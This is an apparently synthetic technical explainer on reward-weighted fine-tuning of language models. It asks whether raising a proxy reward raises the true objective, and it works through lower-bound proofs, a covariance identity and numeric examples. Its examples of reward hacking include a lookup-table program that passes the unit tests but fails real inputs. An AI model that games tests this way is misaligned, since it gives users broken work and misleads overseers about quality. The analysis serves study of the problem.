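# Does reward-weighted fine-tuning improve the intended objective when the reward is only a proxy?

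## Reward-weighted fine-tuning and proxy rewards

Reward-weighted fine-tuning trains a machine-learning model, most often a large language model, on its own outputs. The developer samples answers from the model, scores each one, and then runs ordinary supervised training on them, giving more weight to those with higher scores. The method needs no human demonstrations and little code beyond standard training code. It also has some theoretical support, because the weighted training loss corresponds to a lower bound on the average score.

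Suppose a developer wants a model that writes correct programs, and scores each program by the share of unit tests it passes. (A unit test runs the program on one input and compares the result with the expected one.) After a round of training, the model's programs pass more tests. This is some evidence that the model has become better at writing correct programs, but the tests cover perhaps five inputs, and the developer cares about every input that users will supply. The strength of the evidence depends on how the programs came to pass more of the tests.

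### The training loop

A language model writes an answer one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one), and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of these:

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\prod_t \pi_\theta(y_t\mid y_{<t},x)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. This distribution over answers is the model's *policy*, a word that comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning concerned with learning from scores.

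The score is the *reward*. In a task with many steps, such as moving a robot arm, there can be a reward at every step. The *return* is the sum of these rewards, usually with later ones counting for less, and the *expected return* is a policy's average return. A language model usually gets a single score for a complete answer, so the reward and the return are the same. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) writes the quantity to maximise as $J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}[R(x,y)]$, the average reward over prompts and the policy's answers to them.

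Mukherjee, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Clarify by Reinforcement Learning Through Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning*, used the method to teach language models to ask clarifying questions before answering. Their procedure, with an optional last step that other work adds, runs as follows:

1. Freeze a copy of the current model. Its policy, $\pi_0$, is the *base policy*. Draw a prompt and sample an answer from $\pi_0$ (in their case, a whole simulated conversation).
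2. Compute a reward $r\ge 0$ for the answer, and store prompt, answer and reward together.
3. When the dataset is complete, adjust $\theta$ by gradient ascent to raise $\sum_i r_i\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x_i)$. Without the factor $r_i$ this would be plain supervised fine-tuning, which makes every answer in the dataset more probable. With it, an answer that scored 0.8 counts four times as much as one that scored 0.2, and an answer that scored zero drops out.
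4. Optionally, sample a new dataset from the updated model and go round again. When each round selects answers by reward and trains on the selection, the usual name is *expert iteration*.

Mukherjee and colleagues generated 500 conversations for each benchmark and trained on them in a single pass. Each conversation has one reward, which multiplies the log-probability of every question the model asked in it, so a pointless question in a successful conversation gets as much credit as a useful one.

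Policy-gradient reinforcement learning, which includes the widely used algorithms PPO and GRPO, instead follows the gradient of expected reward under the current model. After each update, it therefore needs either fresh samples or a correction by the ratio of new to old probabilities. Russo (2026) shows in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* that, for pass/fail rewards, reward-weighted fine-tuning and policy gradient move in the same direction at the first step but diverge once training continues on samples from the older model.

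If the model could represent any distribution at all and the dataset were infinite, step 3 would have a simple solution, which Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2021), in *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum*, derive for positive rewards. Multiply each answer's old probability by its weight $w$, then divide by the total so that the probabilities for each prompt again sum to one:

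$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)\,w(x,y)}{\sum_{y'}\pi_0(y'\mid x)\,w(x,y')}$$

This is the *exact update*, which a real network with finite data only approximates. The exact update can only shift probability among answers that the base policy already gives, because an answer with zero probability under that policy stays at zero whatever its weight.

### Three ways to turn scores into weights

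The weight need not be the reward itself. Most of the literature uses one of three rules, and the exact update makes them easy to compare. Take a programming prompt to which the base policy gives only three programs. Program A passes one of five tests and comes up 60 percent of the time. Program B passes three tests and comes up 30 percent of the time, and program C passes all five but comes up only 10 percent of the time. Applying the formula gives these new probabilities:

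| Weight | A | B | C | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base policy) | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Raw reward, $r$ | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.58 |
| 1 if $r\ge 0.5$, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| $\exp(r/\beta)$ with $\beta=1$ | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.48 |
| $\exp(r/\beta)$ with $\beta=0.2$ | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 0.83 |

The raw reward works as a weight only if it is never negative. If an answer's weight is negative, training can raise the objective without limit by pushing that answer's probability towards zero, because the logarithm of the probability then goes to minus infinity. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) wanted to learn from bad answers as well as good ones. In *RIFT*, they report that multiplying the loss directly by the reward makes training collapse for this reason, so they used a stabilised loss instead.

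Weights of 0 and 1 amount to filtering, where the model trains only on the answers that pass. This is *rejection-sampling fine-tuning*, a popular method that developers of production language models use. Russo cites STaR, a 2022 method that fine-tunes a model on its own written reasoning whenever the reasoning ends in the right answer. Mukherjee and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both criticize filtering for losing information. In the table, B is three times as common as C both before and after the update, although C passed every test and B did not.

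Filtering can give the same update, in expectation, as raw-reward weighting when rewards are between 0 and 1. Russo treats each reward as the probability of a pass. The filter keeps each answer with that probability, so A survives one time in five and C always survives, and the model trains on the survivors with equal weight.

The exponential rule has a *temperature*, $\beta$. A large $\beta$ leaves the policy nearly unchanged, and a small one puts almost all the weight on the top scores. Since an exponential is always positive, the rule also works with negative rewards. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning-Based Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models* (Uehara, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) derives the rule for models that generate images and molecules. The derivation maximises expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original model, where the penalty is a constant times the KL divergence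 (defined below). The solution is the original policy times the exponentiated reward, renormalised. The constant is the temperature, so $\beta$ sets how heavily moving away from the original model is penalised.

### From payoff procedures to language models

Geoffrey Hinton proposed an early form of reward-weighted fine-tuning, the "relative payoff procedure", in 1989. Dayan and Hinton (1997) proved in *Using Expectation-Maximization for Reinforcement Learning* that, under certain conditions, the procedure increases the mean return even when it makes large changes to the parameters. This was attractive because gradient methods normally have to take small steps to be safe. The proof maps the procedure onto expectation-maximisation, a standard statistical algorithm that alternates between reweighting data and refitting a model to it.

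The name "reward-weighted regression" comes from Peters and Schaal's *Reinforcement Learning by Reward-weighted Regression for Operational Space Control* (2007), which built on that proof to control robot arms. With normally distributed motor commands, the fitting step reduces to weighted least squares. A simulated three-joint arm needed about two hours of real-time training to follow a figure of eight accurately, and a simulated seven-joint arm ran for about six hours. The rewards were negative costs with no lower limit, so Peters and Schaal had to transform them into positive numbers first. They assumed that a suitable increasing transformation would leave the best policy unchanged, but Štrupl and colleagues later showed that the best policy can change. The choice of weight can therefore alter what the training optimises even when the ordering of the scores stays the same.

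In *Advantage-Weighted Regression*, Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019) used the exponentiated *advantage* as the weight and reused data from earlier rounds. The advantage is the return minus the return that the policy typically earns from the same situation. In their experiments, this subtraction made a large difference. It cancels out of the exact update for a single situation, but it changes how much each situation counts relative to the others when one network has to fit them all. They also capped the weights, which could otherwise grow large enough to make the gradients explode. With this method, a simulated humanoid learned a spin kick and a simulated dog learned to canter. The language-model versions follow the same recipe, with prompts in place of situations and answers in place of movements.

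### Why the reward is a proxy

Peters and Schaal could write a formula for what they wanted from the arm, but nobody has one for a helpful answer or a sound proof. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes a ground-truth reward, which would capture the intended behaviour exactly but which developers can rarely specify, from the proxy they train on instead. The first is the *true objective*, which the designers want to raise, and the second is the *proxy reward*.

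One common proxy is a learned reward model. People compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and its output becomes the reward. Researchers usually evaluate a reward model by its ranking accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons in which it gives the preferred answer the higher score. Shang and colleagues object that this measure counts all misrankings equally, even though some harm training far more than others.

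A language model can also grade the answers, and it may be the same model that is being trained. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) studies a simple version of this, in which the reward for an answer is the log-probability that the current model assigns to it. This reward measures how typical the answer is of the model, so it tracks correctness only to the extent that the model's more likely answers are also better.

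Rewards for code and mathematics are also proxies, even though a program can check the result. Unit tests are always incomplete, and a function that handles only the tested inputs passes all of them. Answer checkers for mathematics mostly compare the final answer with a key. Shang and colleagues note that these checkers usually skip the intermediate steps and sometimes misread the answer. A derivation with two mistakes that cancel therefore gets full marks, while a correct fraction in an unexpected format may get none.

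The weighting rule can also create a gap between the training objective and the intended one. Russo observes that even if a score measured the true objective perfectly, filtering at a cutoff would change the goal from maximizing the average score to maximizing how often the score exceeds the cutoff.

### Drift, selection and failure

This literature often uses two measures of how far training has moved a policy. Both start from the ratio of an answer's new probability to its old one. The *KL divergence* is the average logarithm of that ratio over answers drawn from the new policy. The *chi-squared divergence* is the variance of the ratio over answers drawn from the base policy. Both are zero when the policies are identical, but the chi-squared divergence grows much faster when a rare answer becomes common. In the table above, filtering and the exponential rule with $\beta=0.2$ have similar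 KL divergences from the base policy, 0.92 and 1.06. Their chi-squared divergences are 1.5 and 3.6, because the exponential rule raises program C's probability from 10 percent to 66 percent and calculating the variance squares that large ratio.

Russo quantifies the effect by bounding how much probability a new policy can give to an answer with base probability $\delta$ under a fixed divergence budget. As $\delta$ shrinks, this maximum falls like $1/\log(1/\delta)$ under a KL budget and like $\sqrt{\delta}$ under a chi-squared budget. For a one-in-a-million answer, ignoring constants, the maximum is roughly 0.07 under KL and 0.001 under chi-squared.

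A developer can also use a proxy reward without any training, by drawing $n$ answers and keeping the one with the highest proxy reward. This is called *best-of-n*. With $n=4$, the base policy in the example would return program C about 34 percent of the time. Uehara and colleagues discuss this kind of selection as an alternative to fine-tuning and point out that it works well only if the model already produces high-scoring outputs reasonably often.

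*Reward hacking* is behaviour that earns proxy reward by means the designers did not intend. Program C would be a reward hack if it were a lookup table of the five expected outputs and failed on every other input, while A and B handled 20 and 60 percent of real inputs, in line with their scores. Shang and colleagues define the term by its result, namely that maximising the proxy leads to poor performance on the true reward.

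*Overoptimization* occurs when the proxy reward keeps rising while the true objective falls. Uehara and colleagues describe it as a particular danger when the reward model is trained on a fixed dataset, because fine-tuning can push the policy towards outputs unlike any in that data, where the predicted reward is high but the true reward is low. The three programs show the same pattern. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.2 raises the average test score from 0.48 to 0.83 but lowers the share of real inputs handled correctly from 0.31 to 0.18. Reward hacking can also spread without overoptimization. Filtering at 0.5 raises the lookup table's share from 10 to 25 percent, but the share of real inputs handled correctly also rises, from 0.30 to 0.45, because the filter removes program A.

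## The lower bound and the reward it applies to

The theoretical case for reward-weighted fine-tuning rests on one inequality with a three-line proof. Mukherjee and colleagues prove it with the reward as the weight. The same steps work for any non-negative weight $w$, so the version below covers raw rewards, filtering and the exponential rule.

### Deriving the bound

Write $J_w(\pi)$ for the average weight that a policy $\pi$ earns over prompts and its own answers. The training samples come from the base policy $\pi_0$, so the proof first rewrites this average as one over the base policy's answers. It does so by importance weighting, which counts each answer in proportion to how much more often $\pi$ gives it than $\pi_0$ does:

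$$J_w(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_0}\big[u\,w(x,y)\big],\qquad u=\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}$$

An answer that has gone from 10 percent to 20 percent has $u=2$, so each old sample of it counts twice. (If $\pi$ gives some answers that $\pi_0$ never gives, the right-hand side leaves them out. Their weights are non-negative, so the right-hand side can then only be too small, and the lower bound still holds.)

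Next comes the inequality $u\ge 1+\log u$, which holds for every positive $u$ because the graph of the logarithm never rises above its tangent at $u=1$. Multiplying both sides by a non-negative weight preserves the direction of the inequality, which gives

$$J_w(\pi)\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_0}\Big[w\Big(1+\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_0}\Big)\Big]\;=\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_0}\big[w\log\pi\big]+C$$

with $C=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_0}[w(1-\log\pi_0)]$. The right-hand side is the *surrogate*, $L(\pi)$. Only its first term depends on the new policy, and that term is the weighted log-likelihood that the training loop raises. The constant $C$ depends only on the base policy and the weights.

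When $\pi=\pi_0$, every ratio is 1 and every logarithm is 0, so $L(\pi_0)=J_w(\pi_0)$. In other words, the bound is tight at the base policy. If training then raises the surrogate at all, improvement follows:

$$J_w(\pi)\;\ge\;L(\pi)\;>\;L(\pi_0)\;=\;J_w(\pi_0)$$

The expected weight rises by at least as much as the surrogate does. This holds even if the steps are large or the model doesn't reach the exact update.

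The bound can be very loose away from the base policy. Each answer contributes a gap of $w(u-1-\log u)$, and the factor in brackets is 0.31 at $u=2$ but 6.7 at $u=10$. Mukherjee and colleagues expect the bound to be loose in practice for this reason, and *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* points out that it deteriorates as the policy drifts. The guarantee still holds, but the surrogate becomes a poor measure of how good the new policy is. For example, a policy that always gives the highest-weighted answer to each prompt has the highest possible expected weight. Yet its surrogate is minus infinity if the base policy ever gives another answer with a positive weight, because the surrogate then includes the logarithm of zero. Training on a fixed set of samples therefore moves the policy toward the exact update, which is usually much worse than the best policy. Drawing new samples from the updated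 policy makes the bound tight again.

Mukherjee and colleagues include the constant $C$ in their lemma, then drop it and claim that the remaining objective equals the expected reward at the base policy. This is wrong because log-probabilities are never positive, so the remaining objective is never positive either, while the expected reward is never negative. For the same reason, the inequality is trivial without the constant. The gap between the two quantities can also be large. An answer of 500 tokens, each with probability one half, has a log-probability of about −347. Their conclusion still holds, because $C$ appears in both $L(\pi)$ and $L(\pi_0)$ and cancels from the difference. Raising the weighted log-likelihood therefore raises the surrogate by the same amount.

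*Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* also omits the constant when it states the bound for pass/fail rewards. In *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, Qin and Springenberg (2025) use the pass/fail case to explain that training on filtered data works as well as it does because it maximises a lower bound on the reinforcement-learning objective. For a developer, only changes in the training loss matter, because its value doesn't indicate the expected reward.

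### The expectation-maximisation form

Dayan and Hinton's 1997 proof used expectation-maximisation, and Xu (2026), in *An Expectation-Maximization Perspective on Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, gives a version for language models. It bounds the logarithm of the expected reward. For any distribution $q$ over prompts and answers,

$$\log J_w(\pi)=\mathcal{L}(\pi,q)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,q^*_\pi)$$

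where $q^*_\pi$ is the distribution that $\pi$ produces, reweighted by $w$ and renormalised. A KL divergence is never negative, so $\mathcal{L}$ is a lower bound. The E-step sets $q$ to the reweighted distribution of the current policy, which makes the divergence zero and the bound tight. The M-step holds $q$ fixed and fits the model to it by maximum likelihood.

The M-step is reward-weighted fine-tuning. Its objective is the weighted log-likelihood divided by $J_w(\pi_0)$, and dividing by a positive constant doesn't change which policy maximises it. Putting the E-step's $q$ into the bound and exponentiating gives

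$$J_w(\pi)\ge J_w(\pi_0)\exp\!\left(\frac{L(\pi)-L(\pi_0)}{J_w(\pi_0)}\right)$$

This is never weaker than the earlier bound, since $e^z\ge 1+z$. For small updates the two are nearly identical.

Xu proves that the expected reward cannot fall if the E-step is exact and the M-step doesn't lower the bound. The algorithm Xu runs instead standardises the rewards within each batch, squashes them into the range from 0 to 1, and subtracts the batch average. Below-average answers therefore get negative weights, which the theorem doesn't cover. Xu presents the theorem as a description of the idealised procedure.

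### Where the true objective drops out

The derivation assumes only that $w$ is non-negative. A developer could set $w$ to the number of commas in the answer, and the proof would guarantee more commas on average. The guarantee applies to whatever quantity the developer uses as the weight, so it doesn't extend to the true objective when the weight is only a proxy.

A case with two answers is enough to show the consequence. Suppose the base policy responds to a programming prompt with one of two programs, each half of the time. The robust program passes two of five unit tests but works on 80 percent of the inputs that users supply. (Perhaps the tests concentrate on unusual inputs.) The brittle program passes three of the five tests but works on only 20 percent of users' inputs. The proxy rewards are then 0.4 and 0.6, and the true rewards are 0.8 and 0.2. Using the proxy reward as the weight,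 the exact update gives:

| | Robust program | Brittle program | Surrogate | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Exact update | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.510 | 0.52 | 0.44 |

The new surrogate is $0.5\,[0.4(1+\log 0.8)+0.6(1+\log 1.2)]=0.510$, a rise of 0.010. The proof requires the proxy reward to rise by at least as much, and it rises by 0.020. Every inequality in the proof holds, but the true reward falls by 0.060.

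The true reward falls because the proxy ranks the two programs in the wrong order. Technical error doesn't explain the fall, since the example has no sampling error, the model fits the target perfectly, and the bound is within 0.01 of the expected proxy reward. The policy also stays close to the base policy, with a KL divergence of 0.02. A smaller step would reduce the loss, but any shift towards the brittle program lowers the true reward. A half-sized step, to probabilities of 0.45 and 0.55, gives a true reward of 0.47. With more than two answers, the sign of the change in true reward depends on the covariance between the weight and the true reward.

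### A repair that fails

One tempting repair is to assume that the proxy can't be too generous. Suppose that every answer's true reward is at least some positive constant $c$ times its proxy reward. Writing $J_*$ for the expected true reward,

$$J_*(\pi)\;\ge\;c\,J_w(\pi)\;\ge\;c\,L(\pi)$$

so the surrogate, multiplied by $c$, is a valid lower bound on the true return. Training raises this lower bound. It sounds as though training must then improve the true return, or at least make improvement likely.

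The two programs satisfy the assumption with $c=1/3$, because the brittle program's true reward is a third of its proxy reward and the robust program's is twice its proxy reward. The lower bound rises from 0.167 to 0.170 while the true return falls from 0.50 to 0.44. This is consistent because the true return started 0.333 above the lower bound and remains above it after the fall.

The repaired bound is no longer tight at the base policy. It would be tight there only if $r^*-cw$, where $r^*$ is the true reward, averaged zero over the base policy's answers. The assumption makes this difference non-negative for every answer, so its average can be zero only if the difference is zero for every answer the base policy gives. The true reward would then be exactly proportional to the proxy on those answers, and the developer would have had no proxy problem.

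The assumption does guarantee a floor for the true return, equal to $c$ times the expected proxy reward. In the example of the two programs, a policy that always writes the brittle one has a proxy reward of 0.6 and a floor of 0.2, which is also its true return. To prove an improvement using this floor, the developer would need $c$ times the new proxy reward to exceed the old true return. Here that would require a proxy reward above 1.5, but passing every test earns only 1.

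The argument fails even with a very good checker. Suppose a checker never accepts a wrong answer but rejects some right ones, perhaps for their format. With pass/fail rewards, this satisfies the assumption with $c=1$. Suppose also that the base policy gives accepted answers 20 percent of the time, right but rejected answers 60 percent of the time, and wrong answers 20 percent of the time. The exact update would keep only accepted answers, all of which are right. But if the network fits that update imperfectly and ends at 30, 20 and 50 percent, the surrogate rises from 0.20 to 0.28 and the proxy from 0.20 to 0.30, while the share of right answers falls from 80 to 50 percent. Both kinds of rejected answer have zero weight in the surrogate, so which kind becomes less likely depends on how the network generalises.

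### What can fail with the right reward

If the developer could measure the true objective and use it as the weight, the bound would apply to that objective. Even then, the guarantee has other conditions, which practical methods often violate.

The key step multiplies $u\ge 1+\log u$ by the reward, and a negative reward reverses the inequality. The surrogate can then rise while the expected reward falls. For example, if three equally likely answers earn 1, 0 and −0.5, changing their probabilities to 0.1, 0.899 and 0.001 raises the surrogate by 0.57 but lowers the expected reward from 0.17 to 0.10.

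Standardised rewards also have this problem. SWiFt, a variant that Mukherjee and colleagues propose, subtracts a mean from each reward and divides by a standard deviation, so some weights are negative unless all the rewards are equal. The three answers above fail in the same way after standardisation. Mukherjee and colleagues prove that the expected standardised reward and the training objective differ by no more than a certain amount, but they concede that this isn't a proper lower bound and that the amount can be large. For a sufficiently flexible model it is infinite, because it includes the maximum of $u-1-\log u$ over all the policies that the model can represent, which grows without limit as the ratio $u$ approaches zero.

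The reason for standardising is that raw rewards can give nearly equal weights. If all rewards lie between 9 and 10, for example, training on the raw weights mostly reproduces the base policy. Adding 9 to both proxy rewards in the two-program case would change the exact update from (0.4, 0.6) to about (0.495, 0.505), although the same program would still score higher. Shifting the rewards to make them positive therefore preserves the guarantee but can make the guaranteed gain tiny.

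Finite samples cause a different problem. The proof averages over every answer the base policy might give, but training uses only the sampled answers. In an extreme case, the developer samples one answer per prompt, every reward is positive, and the model is flexible enough to fit each prompt separately. The training objective is then highest when the model reproduces each sampled answer with certainty, whatever its score. On average, the sampled answers score the same as the base policy's answers, so the expected reward on those prompts doesn't improve. Any gain has to come from what the network shares across prompts.

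A developer can partly check whether training raised the expected weight by holding back some of the base policy's scored answers and computing their weighted log-likelihood before and after training. If the weighted log-likelihood has risen by more than sampling error can explain, the expected weight has risen too. A rise on the training samples is weak evidence, because memorisation can also cause it.

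Russo bounds the effect of an imperfect fit for pass/fail rewards. In text generation, the trained model's success rate differs from that of the exact update by at most $\sqrt{\Delta/2}$, where $\Delta$ is the model's excess loss on successful answers compared with the exact update. This loss is summed over all the tokens in an answer, so guaranteeing a difference of at most five percentage points requires an excess of at most 0.005 for the whole answer, which is demanding for answers of several hundred tokens. The surrogate argument requires much less, since any reduction in the expected loss is enough for some improvement, but it doesn't show how much of the exact update's gain the model keeps.

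Štrupl and colleagues prove that the exact update never lowers the expected reward on any prompt. A network with too little capacity to represent that update may raise the average reward by improving on some prompts and getting worse on others. The paper also shows that, with raw-reward weights, a mismatch with the exact update counts in proportion to how often the prompt occurs and how much reward the current policy already earns on it. If two prompts are equally frequent, one with an average reward of 0.9 has nine times the influence of one with an average of 0.1, so the prompts on which the model most needs to improve have the least influence on the fit.

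Relabelling outcomes can also break the guarantee. Some methods train one policy on many tasks and label each attempt with whatever it achieved, so that a failure at one task becomes a successful example of another. *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* (Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues, 2022) shows that these methods effectively average the policies for the different tasks by pooling their attempts, then reweight the pooled actions by how well they serve each task. The reweighting improves on the pooled policy, but the pooled policy may be much worse than the one the agent already had for that task.

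Suppose there are two goals and two actions. Each action reaches its own goal 60 percent of the time and the other goal 40 percent of the time. An agent that chooses the right action for its assigned goal 90 percent of the time succeeds 58 percent of the time. Pooled over both goals, the two actions are equally common, so the pooled policy reaches any given goal half of the time. Of the attempts that ended at the first goal, 60 percent used the first action, so the agent learns to choose that action 60 percent of the time when assigned that goal, and it succeeds 52 percent of the time. The lower bound holds because 52 percent is higher than the pooled policy's 50 percent, even though the agent's success rate has fallen from 58 percent.

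In the example that Eysenbach and colleagues construct, returns fall by about 13 percent. They also prove that repeating the procedure can make a policy worse in every round, and that neither more data nor a larger model helps, because the pooling itself causes the loss. They propose a modification that guarantees improvement under some assumptions. Ordinary reward-weighted fine-tuning avoids the problem as long as it scores each answer on the prompt that produced it.

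### Convergence to the best score

Even if each round is guaranteed to improve the expected reward, repeated rounds might stall before reaching the best possible policy. Štrupl and colleagues gave the first proof that the policy converges to a global optimum, under strong assumptions. They assumed that rewards are strictly positive, that the initial policy gives some probability to every possible action, and that the algorithm computes each update exactly, with no neural network to introduce errors. With finitely many situations and actions, the remaining shortfall eventually shrinks by at least a constant factor per round. They illustrated the result on a small grid of four rooms, where the learned policy approached the optimum smoothly. For neural networks, they expect convergence to a local optimum at best.

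Brun and Sun (2026), in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, relax two of these assumptions by allowing rewards of zero and initial policies that never take some actions. The limit is then the best policy among those that use only actions the initial policy can take. They still assume exact updates, and they treat only finite problems.

Brun and Sun's main addition is explicit limits on the number of rounds needed, whereas Štrupl and colleagues' rate applies only after some unknown number of rounds. The simplest limit is for problems with a single decision, which matches a language model that gives one complete answer and receives one score. In this case, the number of rounds needed to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best reward grows at most like $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. However, the multiplier depends on the ratio between the best and second-best rewards,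 and it becomes very large when they are close. For problems with many steps and discounted rewards, the limit grows like $1/\varepsilon^p$, where $p$ can be arbitrarily large.

Improvement can be slow. In an example from Russo, two options succeed with probabilities 0.495 and 0.505, and the base policy picks each half of the time. One exact update raises the success rate from 0.5 to 0.50005, which is one percent of the possible gain. The policy takes 110 rounds to get within 0.001 of the best success rate, and Brun and Sun's formula guarantees this within 346 rounds. Brun and Sun regard the slowness as partly an advantage because it avoids drastic changes in behaviour.

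The restriction to available actions also matters for language models, even though a model typically gives every possible answer some positive probability, which formally makes every answer available. An answer with a probability of one in a billion will almost certainly not appear among a few thousand samples, and if it doesn't appear, it has no weight in training.

The optimum in these theorems is the policy with the highest expected weight. In the two-program case, both theorems guarantee convergence to a policy that always writes the brittle program. Each round multiplies the odds of writing that program by 1.5. After ten rounds, the policy writes it 98 percent of the time and the true reward is 0.21, close to the lowest possible value. Slow or stalled optimisation would have done less harm here, so proving that the method optimises well makes the choice of reward more important.

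### The first gradient step

Much of the evidence on training with proxy rewards comes from policy-gradient reinforcement learning. It bears on reward-weighted fine-tuning because of the shared first step, which a comparison of the two gradients explains:

$$\nabla_\theta L=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_0}\big[w\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\big],\qquad \nabla_\theta J_w=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_0}\big[u\,w\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\big]$$

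Xu notes that the two gradients differ only in the ratio $u$. At the base policy, $u$ is 1 for every answer, so the gradients are equal. Russo's lemma covers the same result for pass/fail rewards, with the training loss averaged over only the successful answers. This averaging divides the gradient by the success rate, so at a success rate of 5 percent the gradient is 20 times as large but has the same direction. Russo therefore describes REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient algorithm, as a special case of imitating successes in which the developer draws new samples after every step.

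The equality holds whatever the weight measures, so neither method has a built-in advantage against a misleading reward at the first step. If the first small policy-gradient step on a proxy raises or lowers the true objective, the first small step of reward-weighted fine-tuning on the same proxy does the same.

With further training on the same samples, reward-weighted fine-tuning approaches the exact update but does not go past it, so one round leaves the two-program policy writing the brittle program 60 percent of the time. Policy gradient has no such limit and can continue until the policy writes the brittle program almost every time. Long reinforcement-learning runs are therefore better evidence about many rounds of reward-weighted fine-tuning than about one.

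Xu's experiments suggest that leaving out the ratio matters little when the samples are recent. Xu trained four Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on two sets of mathematics problems and compared the results with GRPO, which uses the ratio and limits how far it can move. In seven of the eight comparisons, the final accuracies differed by less than four percentage points, usually in favour of Xu's method. In the eighth, GRPO failed to learn. These results don't test the bound, because Xu's weights can be negative.

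## When one update raises the true objective

In the two-program case, one exact update raised the proxy reward but lowered the true reward. With other answers and scores, the same kind of update can raise both. It raises the true reward when the weight and the true reward are positively correlated across the base policy's answers, and lowers it when they are negatively correlated. A developer can estimate this correlation before training if someone can judge the true quality of a sample of those answers.

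### The covariance identity

Take a single prompt, and let $\mathbb{E}_0$ stand for an average over the base policy's answers to it. The exact update multiplies each answer's probability by $w/\mathbb{E}_0[w]$, so the average true reward afterwards is $\mathbb{E}_0[w\,r^*]/\mathbb{E}_0[w]$. Subtracting the old average gives

$$\Delta J_*=\frac{\mathbb{E}_0[w\,r^*]-\mathbb{E}_0[w]\,\mathbb{E}_0[r^*]}{\mathbb{E}_0[w]}=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_0(w,r^*)}{\mathbb{E}_0[w]}$$

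The covariance is the average product of the two quantities' deviations from their means. It is positive when answers with above-average weights tend to have above-average true rewards. Putting $w$ in place of $r^*$ gives the change in the expected weight, which is the change in the proxy reward when the proxy itself is the weight:

$$\Delta J_w=\frac{\mathrm{Var}_0(w)}{\mathbb{E}_0[w]}$$

The expected weight can't fall, because a variance is never negative. The denominator is positive as long as some answer has a positive weight, so one exact update raises the true reward on a prompt if the covariance there is positive and lowers it if the covariance is negative. Russo derives the same formula as a step in a proof about pass/fail proxies, but the algebra works for any non-negative weight.

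In the two-program case, each program's proxy reward is 0.1 from the mean proxy reward, and its true reward is 0.3 from the mean true reward in the opposite direction. The covariance is therefore −0.03. Dividing it by the mean weight of 0.5 gives a change of −0.06 in the mean true reward.

The covariance involves the weight, which can differ from the score. This is why, for the three programs that included a lookup table, filtering at 0.5 raised the share of real inputs handled correctly while exponential weights with $\beta=0.2$ lowered it, even though both rules used the same test scores.

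### An overrated answer

Russo illustrates the chi-squared divergence with a base policy that gives each of two answers 49 percent of the time and a third answer 2 percent of the time. Suppose the three answers have the following rewards, and the developer uses the proxy reward as the weight:

| Answer | Base probability | True reward | Proxy reward | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.49 | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.551 |
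| B | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.426 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.023 |

The average proxy reward rises from 0.552 to 0.561 and the average true reward from 0.743 to 0.761, even though C has the highest proxy reward and the lowest true reward.

Splitting the covariance into pairs of answers shows why. It equals the sum, over all pairs, of

$$\pi_0(y)\,\pi_0(y')\,\big(w(y)-w(y')\big)\big(r^*(y)-r^*(y')\big)$$

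The pair A and B contributes 0.0101. The proxy wrongly ranks C above both A and B, but those two pairs contribute only −0.0001 and −0.0003. The total is 0.0097, and dividing it by the mean weight of 0.552 gives the gain of 0.018.

The proxy orders only one of the three pairs correctly. Its ranking accuracy is one in three if every pair counts equally, but 92 percent if the pairs are sampled from the base policy and pairs of identical answers are excluded. Neither figure depends on the size of the reward gaps, whereas the covariance multiplies each pair's frequency by its gap in proxy reward and its gap in true reward. Shang and colleagues object that ranking accuracy treats all misrankings alike, and the covariance makes that objection precise.

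Whether a reward function is a good proxy depends partly on the base policy. If C were more common, with A and B sharing the rest equally, the gain would shrink, reaching zero when C made up a third of the answers. Above a third, the update would lower the true reward, even though no score had changed.

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) build this dependence into their definition of a proxy, which is a reward that correlates positively with the true reward over the behaviour of a chosen base policy. They reason that designers pick a measure with some typical behaviour in mind, such as average vehicle speed as a measure of traffic flow among ordinary human drivers. They contrast this with a stricter definition from Skalse and colleagues (2022), under which a proxy is "unhackable" only if it is equivalent to the true reward up to scaling. Hardly any practical reward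 would meet that standard, but many could correlate positively with the true reward under a particular policy.

A rare bad answer usually does little damage in one round. C's probability rises only from 2.0 to 2.3 percent, although further rounds would keep raising it. Each round multiplies an answer's probability by $w/\mathbb{E}_0[w]$, so with scores of at most 1 and an average of 0.5, the probability can at most double. A strict filter can increase it much more. If one answer in a thousand passes, a passing hack with a base probability of one in ten thousand makes up 10 percent of the new policy.

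### Covariance within each prompt

A language model answers many prompts, and the exact update renormalises the probabilities for each one. The overall change is therefore an average of separate changes:

$$\Delta J_*=\mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_0(w,r^*\mid x)}{\mathbb{E}_0[w\mid x]}\right]$$

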